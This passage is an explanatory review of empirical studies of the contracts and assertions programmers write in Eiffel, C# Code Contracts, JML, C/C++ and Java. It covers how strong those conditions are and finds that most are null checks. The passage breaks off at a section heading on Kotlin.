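# Empirical studies of the contracts and assertions programmers actually write

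## What are contracts and assertions, and what makes one stronger than another?

An assertion is a true-or-false condition that a programmer writes into a program to state what should hold at that point. A contract is a set of such conditions attached to a routine (a function, procedure or method) or to a class, the template from which an object-oriented program creates its objects. Both appear in the source code next to the instructions they describe, so they document the code, and in most systems the computer can evaluate them, so they also test it. The idea grew out of research on proving programs correct, which Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra began in the 1960s and 1970s.

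Researchers have examined millions of lines of real code and found that a large share of the conditions programmers write in contracts check that some piece of data exists. The value of such a check depends on how many wrong programs it would catch. The same is true of specifications people write to check code produced by AI systems.

### Who owes what

The word "contract" comes from Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel around the idea. Meyer (1992) explained it in *Applying "Design by Contract"* using the example of a Paris courier. The client hands over a package of at most 5 kilos and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. If the package weighs 10 kilos, the courier owes the client nothing.

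In software, the client is the code that calls a routine. A precondition is a condition that must be true when the routine is called, and the client must ensure it. A postcondition must be true when the routine returns, provided the precondition held, and the routine's author must ensure it. A class invariant must be true of an object whenever code outside the class can use it, which means once the object has been created and before and after every call to a public routine. The invariant may be temporarily false while a routine runs, as long as the routine restores it before returning. The class's author is responsible for maintaining the invariant.

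Each of these can consist of several conditions, or clauses, all of which must hold. When one fails, the kind of clause shows where the bug is. Meyer wrote that a broken precondition is a bug in the caller and a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine. He therefore made it a strict rule that a condition belongs either in the precondition or in an "if" inside the routine, never in both. Otherwise the caller's programmer and the routine's programmer both write the check, or each assumes that the other has.

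A plain assertion concerns one point in the code, and whoever wrote the code leading up to that point has to make it true, so there is no second party. Microsoft (2009) made the same distinction when it introduced contracts for .NET. The older Debug.Assert covers a single point, while a programmer declares a contract once and it applies at every exit from a method.

### The same contract in four notations

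Here is a shortened version of the bank account example from the Eiffel tutorial *ET*, with a simpler invariant. The keyword `require` introduces the precondition, `ensure` introduces the postcondition, and `old balance` means the balance when the routine started.

```eiffel
deposit (sum: INTEGER)
    require
        sum >= 0
    do
        balance := balance + sum
    ensure
        balance = old balance + sum
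    end

invariant
    balance >= 0
```

In Code Contracts, Microsoft's library for C# and the other .NET languages, programmers write contracts as calls to library methods and put the invariant in a separate method.

```csharp
public void Deposit(int sum) {
    Contract.Requires(sum >= 0);
    Contract.Ensures(Balance == Contract.OldValue(Balance) + sum);
    Balance += sum;
}

[ContractInvariantMethod]
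private void ObjectInvariant() {
    Contract.Invariant(Balance >= 0);
}
```

The tools that act on these calls were a separate download, as Albahari points out. Microsoft later made the project open source and keeps the old *Code Contracts* page "for historical interest".

The Java Modeling Language, or JML, puts contracts in specially marked comments. An ordinary Java compiler skips them and JML's own tools read them.

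```java
//@ public invariant balance >= 0;

//@ requires sum >= 0;
//@ ensures balance == \old(balance) + sum;
public void deposit(int sum) { balance += sum; }
```

With nothing but Java's `assert` statement, the programmer has to do the bookkeeping by hand. (In C the statement looks almost the same, with parentheses around the condition.)

```java
public void deposit(int sum) {
    assert sum >= 0;
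    int before = balance;
    balance += sum;
    assert balance == before + sum;
}
```

The last version is more fragile. If someone later adds an early `return`, execution skips the final check without warning. A caller who sees only the routine's name and arguments also can't tell that the assertions are there.

### Two ways of checking

Runtime checking means evaluating the clauses while the program runs. The program checks preconditions on entry to a routine and postconditions on exit, and raises an error if one fails. Eiffel programmers choose a level of checking for each class, from nothing to everything, with preconditions alone as the default. The tutorial recommends checking everything during testing, and only preconditions or nothing in the released program, because the checks slow it down. Runtime checking can only find violations in runs that actually take place.

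Static checking means analysing code, without running it, to show that its contracts hold. *Specification and Verification*, by Barnett, Fähndrich and colleagues, describes how this works in Spec#, their extension of C#. The verifier takes one method at a time. It assumes the method's precondition, translates the body into a mathematical formula, and uses an automatic theorem prover to check whether the postcondition must follow. When the body calls another method, the verifier relies on that method's contract instead of analysing its body. It checks that the called method's precondition holds, treats everything the method might have modified as unknown, and then assumes its postcondition. Verifiers therefore need frame conditions, clauses stating what a routine leaves unchanged, because without them a single call could invalidate everything established before it.

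The Spec# verifier is conservative, so it sometimes warns about correct methods. Barnett and colleagues judged it impractical to check every contract statically or to check every one at run time, so Spec# combines the two. They also saw a continuing need for testing, since a proof covers only the properties that somebody wrote down.

### Strength

CodeGuru's *Code Contracts in .NET* also has a deposit method. Its precondition is `amount > 0`, and its postcondition requires only that the new balance be greater than the old one. If a bug made the method add exactly 1 to the account whatever the customer deposited, the method would always satisfy this postcondition, but it would violate the Eiffel one for every deposit other than 1.

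The Eiffel postcondition is the stronger of the two. A condition P is stronger than a condition Q if Q accepts everything that P accepts, but not the reverse, which means that P implies Q and Q does not imply P. Wang's lecture slides, *Program Correctness* (2017), use sets to explain why `x > 4` is stronger than `x > 3`: the whole numbers that satisfy `x > 4` (5, 6, 7 and so on) all belong to the larger set that starts at 4. The strongest condition is False, which accepts nothing. The weakest is True, which accepts everything and is equivalent to leaving out the postcondition.

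Some pairs of assertions cannot be ranked by strength. For example, neither "greater than 3" nor "even" implies the other. Clause counts in real programs are also a weak guide to strength. A routine can have five clauses that each require some reference to be non-null and still leave its result unconstrained, while a single equation like `balance = old balance + sum` determines the new balance exactly.

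The effect of strengthening a contract depends on which side gets stronger. "The stronger the precondition, the heavier the burden on the client," Meyer wrote, and the easier the job for the routine. *Contracts in Practice* (Estler, Furia and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with a class that stores measurements. In the first version, the routine that adds a number requires only that the number not already be in the list. The second version also requires that the number not be negative. Every caller must now guarantee one more thing, and a copying routine elsewhere in the class, which passes numbers along without checking them, may violate the new precondition. Fewer test calls to the routine are now valid, so it becomes harder to test, but mistakes in its callers become easier to catch.

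A stronger postcondition requires the routine's programmer to guarantee more. Callers can therefore rely on more, and a test is more likely to expose a mistake.

The same reasoning gives Meyer's rule for inheritance, where one class takes over another's routines and may replace them with its own versions. The new version may weaken the precondition or strengthen the postcondition, but must never do the opposite. A caller who has read only the original contract can then still rely on it.

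### A worked example: sorting three numbers

A routine that must return a list of numbers in ascending order should return [1,2,3] when called with [3,1,2]. To keep the counting simple, we consider only results made up of the values 1 to 3. A programmer might write the following four postconditions, ordered from weakest to strongest.

| Postcondition | Results it accepts | Accepts [1,1,1]? |
|---|---|---|
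| Not null | lists of any length | yes |
| Same length as the input | 27 | yes |
| Same length and in order | 10 | yes |
| In order and a rearrangement of the input | 1 | no |

The 27 results come from three choices for each of three positions. The ten results in order are [1,1,1], [1,1,2], [1,1,3], [1,2,2], [1,2,3], [1,3,3], [2,2,2], [2,2,3], [2,3,3] and [3,3,3].

"Not null" is a presence check, which requires only that data exist. It would catch a routine that returned nothing, but no other mistake. The bank account's `sum >= 0` is a range check, which requires only that a number lie within limits. A routine that discards its input and returns the right number of 1s satisfies the third condition for every list, so that condition does not define sorting, though it may appear to at first. Only the last condition rules that routine out. It is a full functional specification, meaning that any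 program satisfying it does what was intended.

A small change in wording can make a condition accept wrong outputs. Suppose a sorting function's output must be in ascending order and "a rearrangement of the input", and the programmer replaces the second requirement with "same length as the input, and containing the same values". For the input [3,1,2], both versions accept only [1,2,3]. For [3,1,1], the new version accepts the correct output, [1,1,3], but also [1,3,3], which has lost a 1 and gained a 3. So one condition can be weaker than another even if both accept the same outputs for the example someone tried.

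Static checking does not make up for a weak postcondition. A verifier could prove that the routine returning only 1s meets the third postcondition. Polikarpova, Furia and Meyer (2010) write in *Specifying Reusable Components* that weak postconditions are easy to establish but give little confidence that the verified routine is correct. Weak postconditions also make it harder to prove things about other code. If a program sorts a list and then takes the first element as the minimum of the input, a verifier cannot use the third postcondition to prove that this element is the minimum, because the postcondition does not relate the output values to the input values.

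### Meyer's trade-off

The first two postconditions in the table fit into short Boolean expressions, the kind every programmer writes in an "if". The third needs more, because "in order" is a claim about every pair of neighbours in the list. Logicians call the phrase "for all" a quantifier. JML has one, so a programmer can write the condition out:

```java
//@ ensures (\forall int i; 0 < i && i < \result.length;
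//@                         \result[i-1] <= \result[i]);
```

In Eiffel, as Meyer described it in 1992, an assertion was an ordinary executable Boolean expression, plus `old` and little else. A programmer who needed "for all" could write a Boolean function containing a loop and call it from the contract, as in `ensure is_sorted (Result)`. Meyer considered this an acceptable trade-off between reliability, efficient code and overall simplicity for a language meant for industry. The 2010 paper with Polikarpova and Furia adds that contracts use the same notation as the program to make writing them "palatable to the programmer". Chalin (2006), in *Are Practitioners Writing Contracts?*, thought that restricting assertions to ordinary Boolean expressions had kept them within reach of practitioners.

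Writing contracts this way limits what they can express, as Eiffel's own libraries show. The standard linked list has a routine that inserts an element to the right of the current position. According to Polikarpova and colleagues, its postcondition specified that the list is one element longer and that the current position has not moved, but not where the new element went or that the old ones survived. A routine in the Gobo library, which Chalin reprints, computes an "exclusive or" over any number of true-or-false values. Its postcondition has executable clauses for zero, one and two values, but the general case, that exactly one value is true, appears only as a comment.

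In *Design by Contract*, an interview with Venners (2003), Meyer called adding quantifiers "largely a mistake", partly because they would not be enough. The logic they come from cannot express that a graph has no cycles, whereas a Boolean function can easily test for one. This is a good argument about what the notation can express in principle. It is less convincing about what people will bother to write, since somebody still has to program `is_sorted`, or a test for rearrangements, correctly and without side effects. Meyer conceded in the same interview that it was "less easy" to state that the rest of a list stays as it was, and that programmers still left ambitious properties of this kind in comments.

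Eiffel has since added quantified expressions, which programmers can write either with keywords or with the symbols ∀ and ∃. *Right and wrong* (Meyer, 2022) describes this notation and mentions using it in a class invariant for an array of hash tables of linked lists.

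## What do programmers write in Eiffel, C# Code Contracts and JML?

Programmers who have a contract notation use it mostly to require that a reference is not null (`Void` in Eiffel), meaning that it points to an actual object. Range checks are far less common, and conditions that relate a routine's result to its input are rarer still. The share of null checks depends on the language and on what the researchers counted. For preconditions alone, it ranges from 36% to 100% across individual projects.

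### Three counts

In 2006 Eiffel was the only active language with contracts built in, and Chalin wanted to know whether its users wrote them. Chalin first collected open-source Eiffel code, then asked developers, through an Eiffel newsletter and mailing lists, to run a counting script on their own programs and send in the totals. This let companies take part without sharing their source code, and five proprietary projects supplied 55% of the material. The rest came from 79 open-source projects and the libraries and samples included with the EiffelStudio development environment. In total, the study covered 85 projects, 48,508 classes and 7.9 million lines.

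The script counted lines, excluding blank lines, ordinary comments and the documentation blocks in Eiffel classes, but including comments written in place of an assertion. Of the remaining 5.6 million lines, 280,187 (5.0%) were assertion lines. Preconditions accounted for 50% of these, postconditions for 40% and class invariants for 7.1%, and plain assertions inside routines made up most of the rest. Just over half of the classes (52.4%) had no assertions of their own, though some may have inherited contracts from a parent class.

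Chalin compared the 5.0% for Eiffel with Hoare's estimate that 1% of the lines in Microsoft Office are assertions, and with an average estimate of 3.2% from programmers in an earlier survey. The Eiffel figure is the highest, but the other two were not measured.

*Case Studies and Tools for Contract Specifications* (Schiller, Donohue and colleagues, 2014) sorted contracts by what they require. It covered the 90 open-source C# projects, with 3.5 million lines in total, that the software directory Ohloh listed as using Code Contracts. These were about one in 500 of the 44,440 C# projects Ohloh indexed at the time. A program split every contract into clauses and categorized each clause by its form. It found 43,823 clauses, roughly one for every 80 lines of code.

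Estler and colleagues followed contracts over time in all three languages, analysing the revision histories of 21 projects, eight in Eiffel, seven in C# and six in Java with JML. The latest versions of these projects total 830,747 lines, about a tenth of what Chalin covered. They report more than 260 million lines of code and specification, but Meyer, who co-wrote the study, explains in his blog post *New article* that this figure adds up the programs' whole revision history. A 10,000-line program with 100 revisions therefore contributes a million lines, even if most of those lines never changed.

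### Whose code was it?

All three samples tend to over-represent programmers who like contracts. Estler and colleagues did this on purpose, by requiring each project to have at least 30 revisions and contracts on at least 5% of its program elements. Of the 44 projects they screened that officially used JML, only six met both conditions. The other 38 had a very short history, hardly any contracts, or both.

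Of the 21 projects that qualified, 14 had contracts on at least 35% of their public routines, and seven had them on at least half. These figures describe committed users. In AdaCore's *Studies of Contracts in Practice* (2014), Yannick Moy, who works on a contract-based verification tool, looked up the developers and concluded that active supporters of formal specification had developed 20 of the 21 projects. The exception was Shweet, a messaging application and the smallest project at 2,352 lines. Members of the Microsoft research group that built Code Contracts developed four of the seven C# projects, and all six Java projects came out of work on tools for JML. One of the Eiffel projects, AutoTest, came from Estler and colleagues' own research group.

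Meyer drew a much more optimistic conclusion from the same data. He wrote that programmers whose environment supports contracts "apply them as a matter of course." The data can't support that claim, because the sample included only projects with contracts. Estler and colleagues also analyzed ten Eiffel projects by students, most of whom had little or no experience with the language, and found several of the same trends on a smaller scale. This is some evidence that the trends don't depend on expert programmers, but the students wrote the projects for a software engineering course, and all ten had received good marks.

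Chalin worried instead that the developers who volunteered would be unusually keen on assertions. The proprietary code had fewer assertions than the open-source code (4.2% of lines against 5.8%), which is somewhat reassuring. EiffelStudio's own libraries and samples had the most, at 6.7%. Still, people who choose Eiffel may well choose it for its contracts. Schiller and colleagues used the loosest selection criterion, requiring only that a C# project use Code Contracts somewhere.

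Enthusiasts should write more contracts than other programmers, and probably stronger ones. The samples therefore overstate how often programmers write contracts and, if anything, make contracts look stronger than they usually are.

### Mostly null checks

Of the 43,823 clauses in the C# projects, 32,072 (73%) only checked that some data was present. Schiller and colleagues put these in a group they called common-case, along with frame conditions and checks that an index is within bounds. Repetitive clauses restate a line of the code, for instance that a method returns what its return statement returns. They called everything else application-specific. The table gives each category's median and mean share of a project's clauses over the 90 projects, with zero meaning less than half a percent.

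| Kind of clause | Example of what it requires | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All common-case | | 80% | 75% |
| Nullness | an argument is not null | 67% | 66% |
| Null or blank | a string is neither null nor empty | 4% | 7% |
| Non-empty | a list has at least one element | 0% | 1% |
| Index bounds | an index is smaller than the list's length | 0% | 1% |
| Frame condition | a field keeps its old value | 0% | 0% |
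| All repetitive | | 0% | 3% |
| Getter or setter | a field equals the argument | 0% | 2% |
| Return value | the result equals the returned expression | 0% | 0% |
| All application-specific | | 18% | 22% |
| Constant | a field equals 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Lower or upper bound | a count is at least 0 | 3% | 6% |
| State update | a field is larger than before the call | 0% | 0% |
| Comparison | two arguments are not equal | 3% | 5% |
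| Membership | a list contains a given element | 0% | 1% |
| Indicator | the object's `IsEnabled` property is true | 1% | 5% |
| Implication | if a list is not null, it is not empty | 1% | 2% |
| Other | a function gives equal values for two arguments | 1% | 3% |

Most of these contracts are null checks. On average, the three kinds of presence check make up 74% of a project's clauses, and the two kinds of range check make up 7%.

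AdaCore quotes a figure of 75% from this study as the share of presence checks. That figure matches the mean for the whole common-case group, which also includes index checks. The 73% pools the clauses of all the projects, so large projects count for more.

If anything, 73% is too low. The program classified clauses by their form, and some clauses with an elaborate form require very little. The implication in the table, that a list is not empty if it exists, is close to a presence check. Schiller and colleagues reprint a postcondition from Quick Graph, a library of graph algorithms, as an example of a contract that untrained readers would find hard to follow. It runs over several lines and tests every element of a list, but it requires only that, if the method returns true, the list it returns exists and contains no nulls. The program presumably classified this postcondition as application-specific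 because it has the form of an implication.

Estler and colleagues found the same pattern in most of their projects. Their figures are the percentage of contracts of each kind that contain a null check. Each range runs from the lowest project to the highest.

| Language | Preconditions | Postconditions | Class invariants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel | 36–93% | 7–62% | 14–86% |
| C# | 80–96% | 34–92% | 97–100% |
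| Java with JML | 88–100% | 28–100% | 50–77% |

The ranges leave out a few outliers, such as Umbra, a Java project with very few contracts, and Quickgraph (Estler and colleagues' spelling of Quick Graph), where only 20% of invariants contained a null check.

Eiffel is different, especially in its postconditions. Chalin found Void checks in 35% of all assertion lines. The share was 45% for precondition lines, 49% for invariant lines and only 20% for postcondition lines. Chalin did not classify the other 80% of postcondition lines, so the count doesn't show whether they were strong.

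Projects within one language also differ. In Sando, a C# code search engine, 91% of precondition clauses and all postcondition clauses were common-case, and there were no invariants. The developer of the Labs Framework, a tool for demonstrating software libraries, wrote frame conditions because they ran Microsoft's static checker. The framework also had more indicator clauses than the other three projects Schiller and colleagues examined closely. One use of these clauses was to specify that a caller may use certain methods only while a "lab" is active.

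### Why the percentages don't line up

It is tempting to put 35% for Eiffel next to 73% for C# and 96% for some C# preconditions and read off a trend. But Chalin counted lines, Schiller and colleagues counted clauses, and Estler and colleagues asked whether a whole precondition, postcondition or invariant contained a null check anywhere. Take a routine that fetches an element from a list:

```eiffel
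item_at (list: LIST [STRING]; i: INTEGER): STRING
    require
        list /= Void
        i >= 1
        i <= list.count
```

One of the precondition's three clauses is a null check, so null checks make up 33% of it by clause. By whole contract, the figure is 100%, because the precondition contains a null check. By line, it is 33% as written, but it would be 100% if a programmer put all three conditions on one line.

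Counting whole contracts can also give a lower percentage than counting clauses. Suppose a program has ten preconditions, one with nine null checks and the other nine with a single range check each. Then half of the 18 clauses are null checks, but only 10% of the preconditions contain one.

Two of the C# projects appear in both 2014 studies, so we can see how the choice of unit plays out in real code.

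| | Common-case share of clauses (Schiller and colleagues) | Contracts with a null check, median over revisions (Estler and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Labs, preconditions | 82% | 96% |
| Labs, postconditions | 64% | 71% |
| Labs, invariants | 82% | 97% |
| Quickgraph, preconditions | 81% | 94% |
| Quickgraph, postconditions | 23% | 34% |
| Quickgraph, invariants | 27% | 20% |

The common-case group includes null checks and several other things, so the left column could never be smaller than the right if both teams had used the same unit on the same code. It is smaller in five of the six rows, by as much as 15 percentage points. Some of the gap may come from the teams studying different versions of the code, but the difference in units is the obvious explanation for most of it.

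Chalin's figures are also closer to those of Estler and colleagues than they appear. Chalin's script counted 63,003 Void checks in 83,712 Eiffel preconditions, so at most 75% of the preconditions contained one. The share would be lower if some contained several, which is possible because the average precondition took up 1.6 lines. The upper limit of 75% is within the 36–93% range that Estler and colleagues give for Eiffel. The difference between Eiffel and C# is probably real, but smaller than the gap between 35% and 73% suggests.

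The choice of denominator matters even more for Quickgraph. Schiller and colleagues included it as an example of a well-annotated project, while Estler and colleagues listed it among the outliers with few contracts. Both descriptions are accurate, because the project has few contracts but some of them are good. Estler and colleagues divided by all the routines, and in the median revision 16% of public routines had any contract at all and 1% had a postcondition. Of the postcondition clauses that exist, Schiller and colleagues found that 47% were application-specific. Some of the library's contracts specify, for instance, what colour a node should have while a graph-colouring algorithm runs. Another 30% of the postcondition clauses repeated the code.

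### What programmers leave out

A clause like the bank account's `balance = old balance + sum` would presumably count as a state update in the C# table, where state updates round to zero. Estler and colleagues got the same result by searching postconditions for the `old` operator. C# postconditions hardly ever used it, and Java postconditions used it in at most 2–3% of cases.

The use of `old` in Eiffel varied widely. In the median revision of GoboStructure, a library of data structures, 39% of postconditions contained it, compared with about 2% in AutoTest. The difference is partly due to what the code does, since `old` is useful for specifying a routine that adds an element to a list but not a function that computes a value without changing anything. A postcondition that uses `old` can still be weak, as the list-insertion routine in Eiffel's own library shows.

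Programmers almost never used quantifiers. Estler and colleagues found practically none in preconditions or postconditions in any of the three languages. In five of the 21 projects, they found quantifiers in 1–10% of class invariants. Schiller and colleagues found no use of the Code Contracts quantifiers in Sando or in Mishra Reader, a news-reading application. Without quantifiers, contracts can require less, because most statements about the contents of a collection need "for all", as ascending order did in the sorting example. A search for quantifiers would miss any loops that programmers had moved into helper functions, but in the C# table even the "other" category, which includes calls to helper functions, averages only 3%.

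Programmers wrote some of the missing content as English comments, which no tool would check. In Chalin's Eiffel code, 9,752 of the 111,420 postcondition lines, or about 9%, were comments in place of assertions, compared with about 1% for preconditions. Chalin suggested that these conditions were either too complex for the notation or too slow to evaluate at run time.

These counts make it very unlikely that many of the contracts were full functional specifications, because a postcondition with no `old`, quantifier or helper function can fully describe only fairly simple routines. None of the three teams tested this directly. Estler and colleagues point out that it is hardly possible to measure a contract's strength precisely, because no algorithm can decide in general whether one condition implies another.

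### Do preconditions dominate?

The studies seem to contradict each other on whether programmers write more preconditions or postconditions. Schiller and colleagues found that 68% of the C# clauses belonged to preconditions, 26% to postconditions and 6% to invariants. Chalin found a much more even split in Eiffel. Estler and colleagues concluded that programmers have no strong preference. More routines had a precondition than a postcondition in ten of their projects, fewer did in nine, and the numbers were equal in two.

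The conflict mostly disappears once we separate how many routines have a precondition from how long the precondition is. Estler and colleagues' conclusion is about the number of routines, but they also report that the average precondition had more clauses than the average postcondition in all but three projects. In the median revision of EiffelBase, the standard Eiffel library, 27% of routines had a precondition, averaging 1.6 clauses, and 24% had a postcondition, averaging 1.46. That makes about 43 precondition clauses and 35 postcondition clauses per 100 routines, so preconditions account for 55% of the total. Preconditions also make up about 55% of the precondition and postcondition lines in Chalin's count.

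The same calculation for the Labs Framework gives 77%, close to the 72% for all the C# projects of Schiller and colleagues (again leaving out invariants). So language matters as well. The six projects in Estler and colleagues' study that favoured preconditions by nine percentage points or more were all in C# or Java, while three of the four that favoured postconditions by that much were in Eiffel. They thought that Eiffel programmers, who have had contracts for longer, might be more thorough about them, while C# and Java programmers might go for the immediate benefit of checking inputs. Their explanation is only a plausible guess, because the study covered 21 projects, nearly all by contract supporters.

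Preconditions are more common in most later counts. The web page *case study codecontracts* covers 12 C# systems with about 8,000 clauses and reports twice as many precondition clauses as postcondition clauses. *Contract Usage and Evolution in Android Mobile Applications* (2024) also reports that preconditions dominate.

Soltani (2020), in *Exploring means to facilitate software debugging*, counted 18,494 contracts in 124 projects that used one of six contract libraries for Java, C++ and Python. Preconditions made up 57% to 89% of the contracts in four of the libraries. Postconditions outnumbered preconditions in JML (35% against 24%) and in the C++ library Boost.Contract (46% against 29%). Soltani presents these results as contradicting Estler and colleagues, whose claim was about routines, not contracts, so the two are not directly comparable. The JML figures come from only eight projects,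 and the precondition share understates the checks on inputs, because a JML programmer can mark a parameter as `non_null` instead of writing a precondition. Soltani counted those marks separately, as 13% of all JML contracts.

The purpose of the code can reverse the pattern. Pearce (2016) counted an average of 0.6 precondition clauses and 3.0 postcondition clauses per function in nine functions from the array module of Whiley, a language designed for verification. Many array functions work on any array, so they need no precondition, but a verifier still needs detailed postconditions. Pearce points out that the count is not a scientific study, and nine functions from one library are weak evidence.

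In C#, most of the contracts programmers write are preconditions. Of the postcondition clauses in the 90 C# projects, 18% merely repeated the code.

### Contracts over time

The revision histories provide little evidence that programmers begin with null checks and add other contracts as the design settles. Over EiffelBase's 1,342 revisions in 19 years, the share of routines with a contract settled at around 40% after a phase of fast early growth. Several other projects followed the same pattern, though major redesigns could disrupt it. AutoTest's share dropped abruptly when its developers merged in a large body of code that had fewer contracts.

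The number of clauses per contract also levelled off in mature projects. When programmers edited a contract, they added clauses somewhat more often than they removed them, but the effect was small. Clause count is a reasonable measure of strength here, because adding a clause while leaving the others unchanged nearly always strengthens a contract. Estler and colleagues read 277 randomly chosen changes and found that the clause count was misleading in only 11. Postconditions grew moderately longer towards the end in a few projects, but not in any of the largest and most mature ones, such as EiffelBase, Boogie and Dafny.

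Estler and colleagues also report that contracts change much less often than the code they describe, but the difference is much smaller among routines that have contracts. They counted the revisions in which at least one routine changed in both its body and its contract, and those in which at least one changed in its body alone. Across all routines, including those without contracts, the second count was higher in all 21 projects. When they looked only at routines with contracts, the gap between the medians shrank from 68 revisions to 11. When they counted individual changes instead of revisions, the difference for those routines was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.19).

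Programmers may have a good reason to leave a contract unchanged, since they can make a routine faster or cleaner without changing what it does. But a weak contract is also easy to leave unchanged, because programmers can rewrite a method many times without violating a clause that only requires a non-null result.

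## What do programmers check in ordinary code with assertions, exceptions and annotations?

Most programmers don't use a contract language. They write their conditions as `assert` statements, as exceptions thrown when a condition fails, or as annotations, which are labels such as `@NonNull` attached to a method, parameter or field for other tools to read. In popular open-source projects these checks are sparse, and a few programs contain most of them. They usually test the code's inputs or the state it runs in, and seldom test whether its result is right.

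Several teams have also asked whether code with more assertions has fewer bugs. The largest early study found fewer bugs in such code, but the effect disappeared when the researchers corrected a mistake in their software.

### How common are asserts?

Hoare wrote in *Assertions* (2003) that a recent count had found "more than a quarter million" assertions in the Microsoft Office code. *Contracts in the Wild* (Dietrich, Pearce and colleagues, 2017) cites that article but gives the number as around 250 million, a thousand times too high. Hoare's separate estimate that assertions make up 1% of Office's lines fits the smaller number much better. At that rate, a quarter of a million assertions would mean about 25 million lines of code, while 250 million would mean 25 billion.

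According to Hoare, these assertions mainly determine whether a test has failed. Microsoft could run a huge set of tests overnight, and each failed assertion saved a record of the program's state for a programmer to study in the morning.

*Assert Use in GitHub Projects* (Casalnuovo, Devanbu and colleagues, 2015) covers 69 open-source C and C++ projects, including Linux and Git, with 35 million lines of code in total. The researchers started with the 100 most popular C and C++ projects on GitHub and dropped 31 to which programmers had added fewer than ten asserts. They searched the projects' histories for the word "assert", including inside longer names such as `DBUG_ASSERT`, and skipped comments and test files. They found asserts in 4.6% of methods overall, 10.7% in C++ and 2% in C.

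Those percentages turned out to be wrong. Git, the system that stores the projects' histories, prints a function name above each change, but it takes that name from the unchanged lines before the change. When a programmer inserted a new function with asserts, Git printed the name of the function above it, so the researchers' software credited the asserts to the wrong function. When a change added a whole new file, Git printed no name, and the software ignored the asserts. Casalnuovo, Devanbu and colleagues wrote a better tool and repeated the count on the same projects in *Replication of Assert Use in GitHub Projects* (2015). The share of functions with asserts rose to 7.6%, and the gap between C++ (9.8%) and C (5.9%) shrank from fivefold to less than twofold.

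Java programmers seem to use asserts less. Kochhar and Lo (2017), in *Revisiting assert use in GitHub projects*, examined 185 Apache Software Foundation Java projects and found asserts in 30,253 of almost two million methods, or 1.5%. They ran the same Git command as the first C and C++ study, so their figure may contain the same kind of error.

These rates are probably too high for ordinary code, because both teams left out projects with hardly any asserts. Kochhar and Lo began with 342 Apache projects, and 157 of them had added fewer than ten asserts in their history.

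### Java programmers throw exceptions instead

Java ignores `assert` statements unless someone switches them on when starting the program. Oracle, which maintains Java, therefore advises programmers not to use them to check the arguments of public methods. Programmers have several other ways to write the bank account's precondition:

```java
// A conditional exception
if (sum < 0) throw new IllegalArgumentException();

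// A call to a checking library, here Google's Guava
Preconditions.checkArgument(sum >= 0);

// An annotation on the parameter
public void deposit(@Min(0) int sum) { ... }
```

Dietrich and colleagues listed 25 such techniques and searched for them in 176 of the most popular programs on Maven Central, a public store of Java software. They did not select programs for their use of contracts, and they counted only checks in code that other programs can use. The latest versions contained 26,465 of these checks.

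| Form of check | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional exception | 15,720 | 59% |
| "Unsupported operation" exception | 3,084 | 12% |
| Call to a checking library | 3,446 | 13% |
| `assert` | 3,284 | 12% |
| Annotation | 931 | 4% |

Conditional exceptions appeared in 155 of the programs and asserts in only 52. An "unsupported operation" exception means that a method exists but always fails when called. Dietrich and colleagues treat it as the strongest possible precondition because no caller can satisfy it, though in practice it usually means that a feature is missing.

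A conditional exception is also not quite a precondition in Meyer's sense, because it is an "if" inside the routine that specifies what happens when the caller passes a bad value. Some programs rely on that behavior. Dietrich and colleagues found classes in ASM, a library for processing compiled Java code, whose only purpose is to check code and throw an exception if it breaks a rule. The exception is the result the caller asked for, so nobody has violated a contract.

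A few programs contain most of the checks. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is 0 if every program has the same number of checks and 1 if a single program has them all. It was 0.74 for all the checks and 0.83 for asserts alone. The search library Lucene and the search engine Elasticsearch together contained half of the asserts, and Guava's own code contained 859 of the 931 annotations. Part of the inequality arises because large programs have more places to put checks. But the typical program has few checks even for its size, with a median of 2.3 per 100 methods, whereas most of the contract enthusiasts' projects had contracts on at least 35% of their public routines.

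The count misses some checks made through a project's own helper classes. HttpClient's developers moved checks into such a class, which a later version of the library, used for web requests, called from 584 places. The search did not recognise these calls, so the count fell from 298 checks in the first version to 26 in the last. Other projects may have helper classes that nobody noticed.

### What do the asserts check?

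Casalnuovo and colleagues read 96 commits (saved sets of changes) from the database MySQL and from Linux in which a programmer had added an assert while apparently fixing a bug. They could connect the assert to the fix in 48 of them. They sorted those asserts into seven kinds, and one assert could belong to several.

| What the assert concerns | MySQL | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| State of the system | 11 | 12 |
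| Comparison with zero or null | 12 | 7 |
| Locks and other concurrency controls | 3 | 5 |
| Bounds and ranges | 4 | 2 |
| A condition that should be impossible | 3 | 2 |
| Validity of memory or a pointer | 2 | 2 |
| Asserts planned for later | 2 | 0 |

Null checks are less dominant here than in the C# contracts, where they and the other presence checks made up about three quarters of the clauses. The second row overstates their share because it combines null with zero, and in C a result of zero often means that an operation succeeded. For example, one MySQL programmer fixed a bug in bulk loading by restarting a transaction, then asserted that the restart had returned zero, which checks that the restart worked rather than just that data exists.

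Kochhar and Lo did something similar for Java. They took up to ten methods from each Apache project, 575 methods in total, and wrote each on a card with its commit message. They then grouped the cards by what the asserts were for, without fixing the groups in advance, and ended up with eight groups.

| Kind of check | Example of what an assert requires |
|---|---|
| Null | a buffer and an encryption key are not null |
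| Process state | a job is waiting for a machine to run on |
| Initialization | a queue is ready for use |
| Resource | a file is a directory |
| Lock | the current thread holds the lock on an index |
| Minimum or maximum | a database record lies within its page's range |
| Collection data or length | two arrays have the same length |
| Implausible condition | the code never reaches a certain branch |

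None of the eight examples relates a method's result to its input, as `balance = old balance + sum` does, but several check more than whether a value is present. An assert that the current thread holds a lock can catch a mistake that might otherwise corrupt data only occasionally and be very hard to reproduce. The closest match to this assert in the C# contracts is the clause that lets a caller use a method only while a "lab" is active.

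Kochhar and Lo write that "a large number" of asserts check for null, but they don't report how many methods fell into each group. *Contract Usage and Evolution in Android Mobile Applications*, by Ferreira, Mendes and Ferreira, later restated "a large number" as "most".

Both samples also come from code with a history of bugs. Kochhar and Lo sampled only methods that a bug fix had touched, and the MySQL and Linux asserts were added in the fixes themselves. Someone who has just tracked down a crash knows which assumption failed and can write a precise assert about it. A programmer writing a new method doesn't have that information and may use null checks more often. Neither team drew a random sample of all asserts, which we would need to test this.

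Casalnuovo and colleagues report that programmers later deleted or modified about 65% of the asserts they had added. Contracts appeared more stable in the histories of contract-heavy projects, but the comparison is rough because the two research teams measured change differently.

### Did Kotlin programmers really prefer postconditions?

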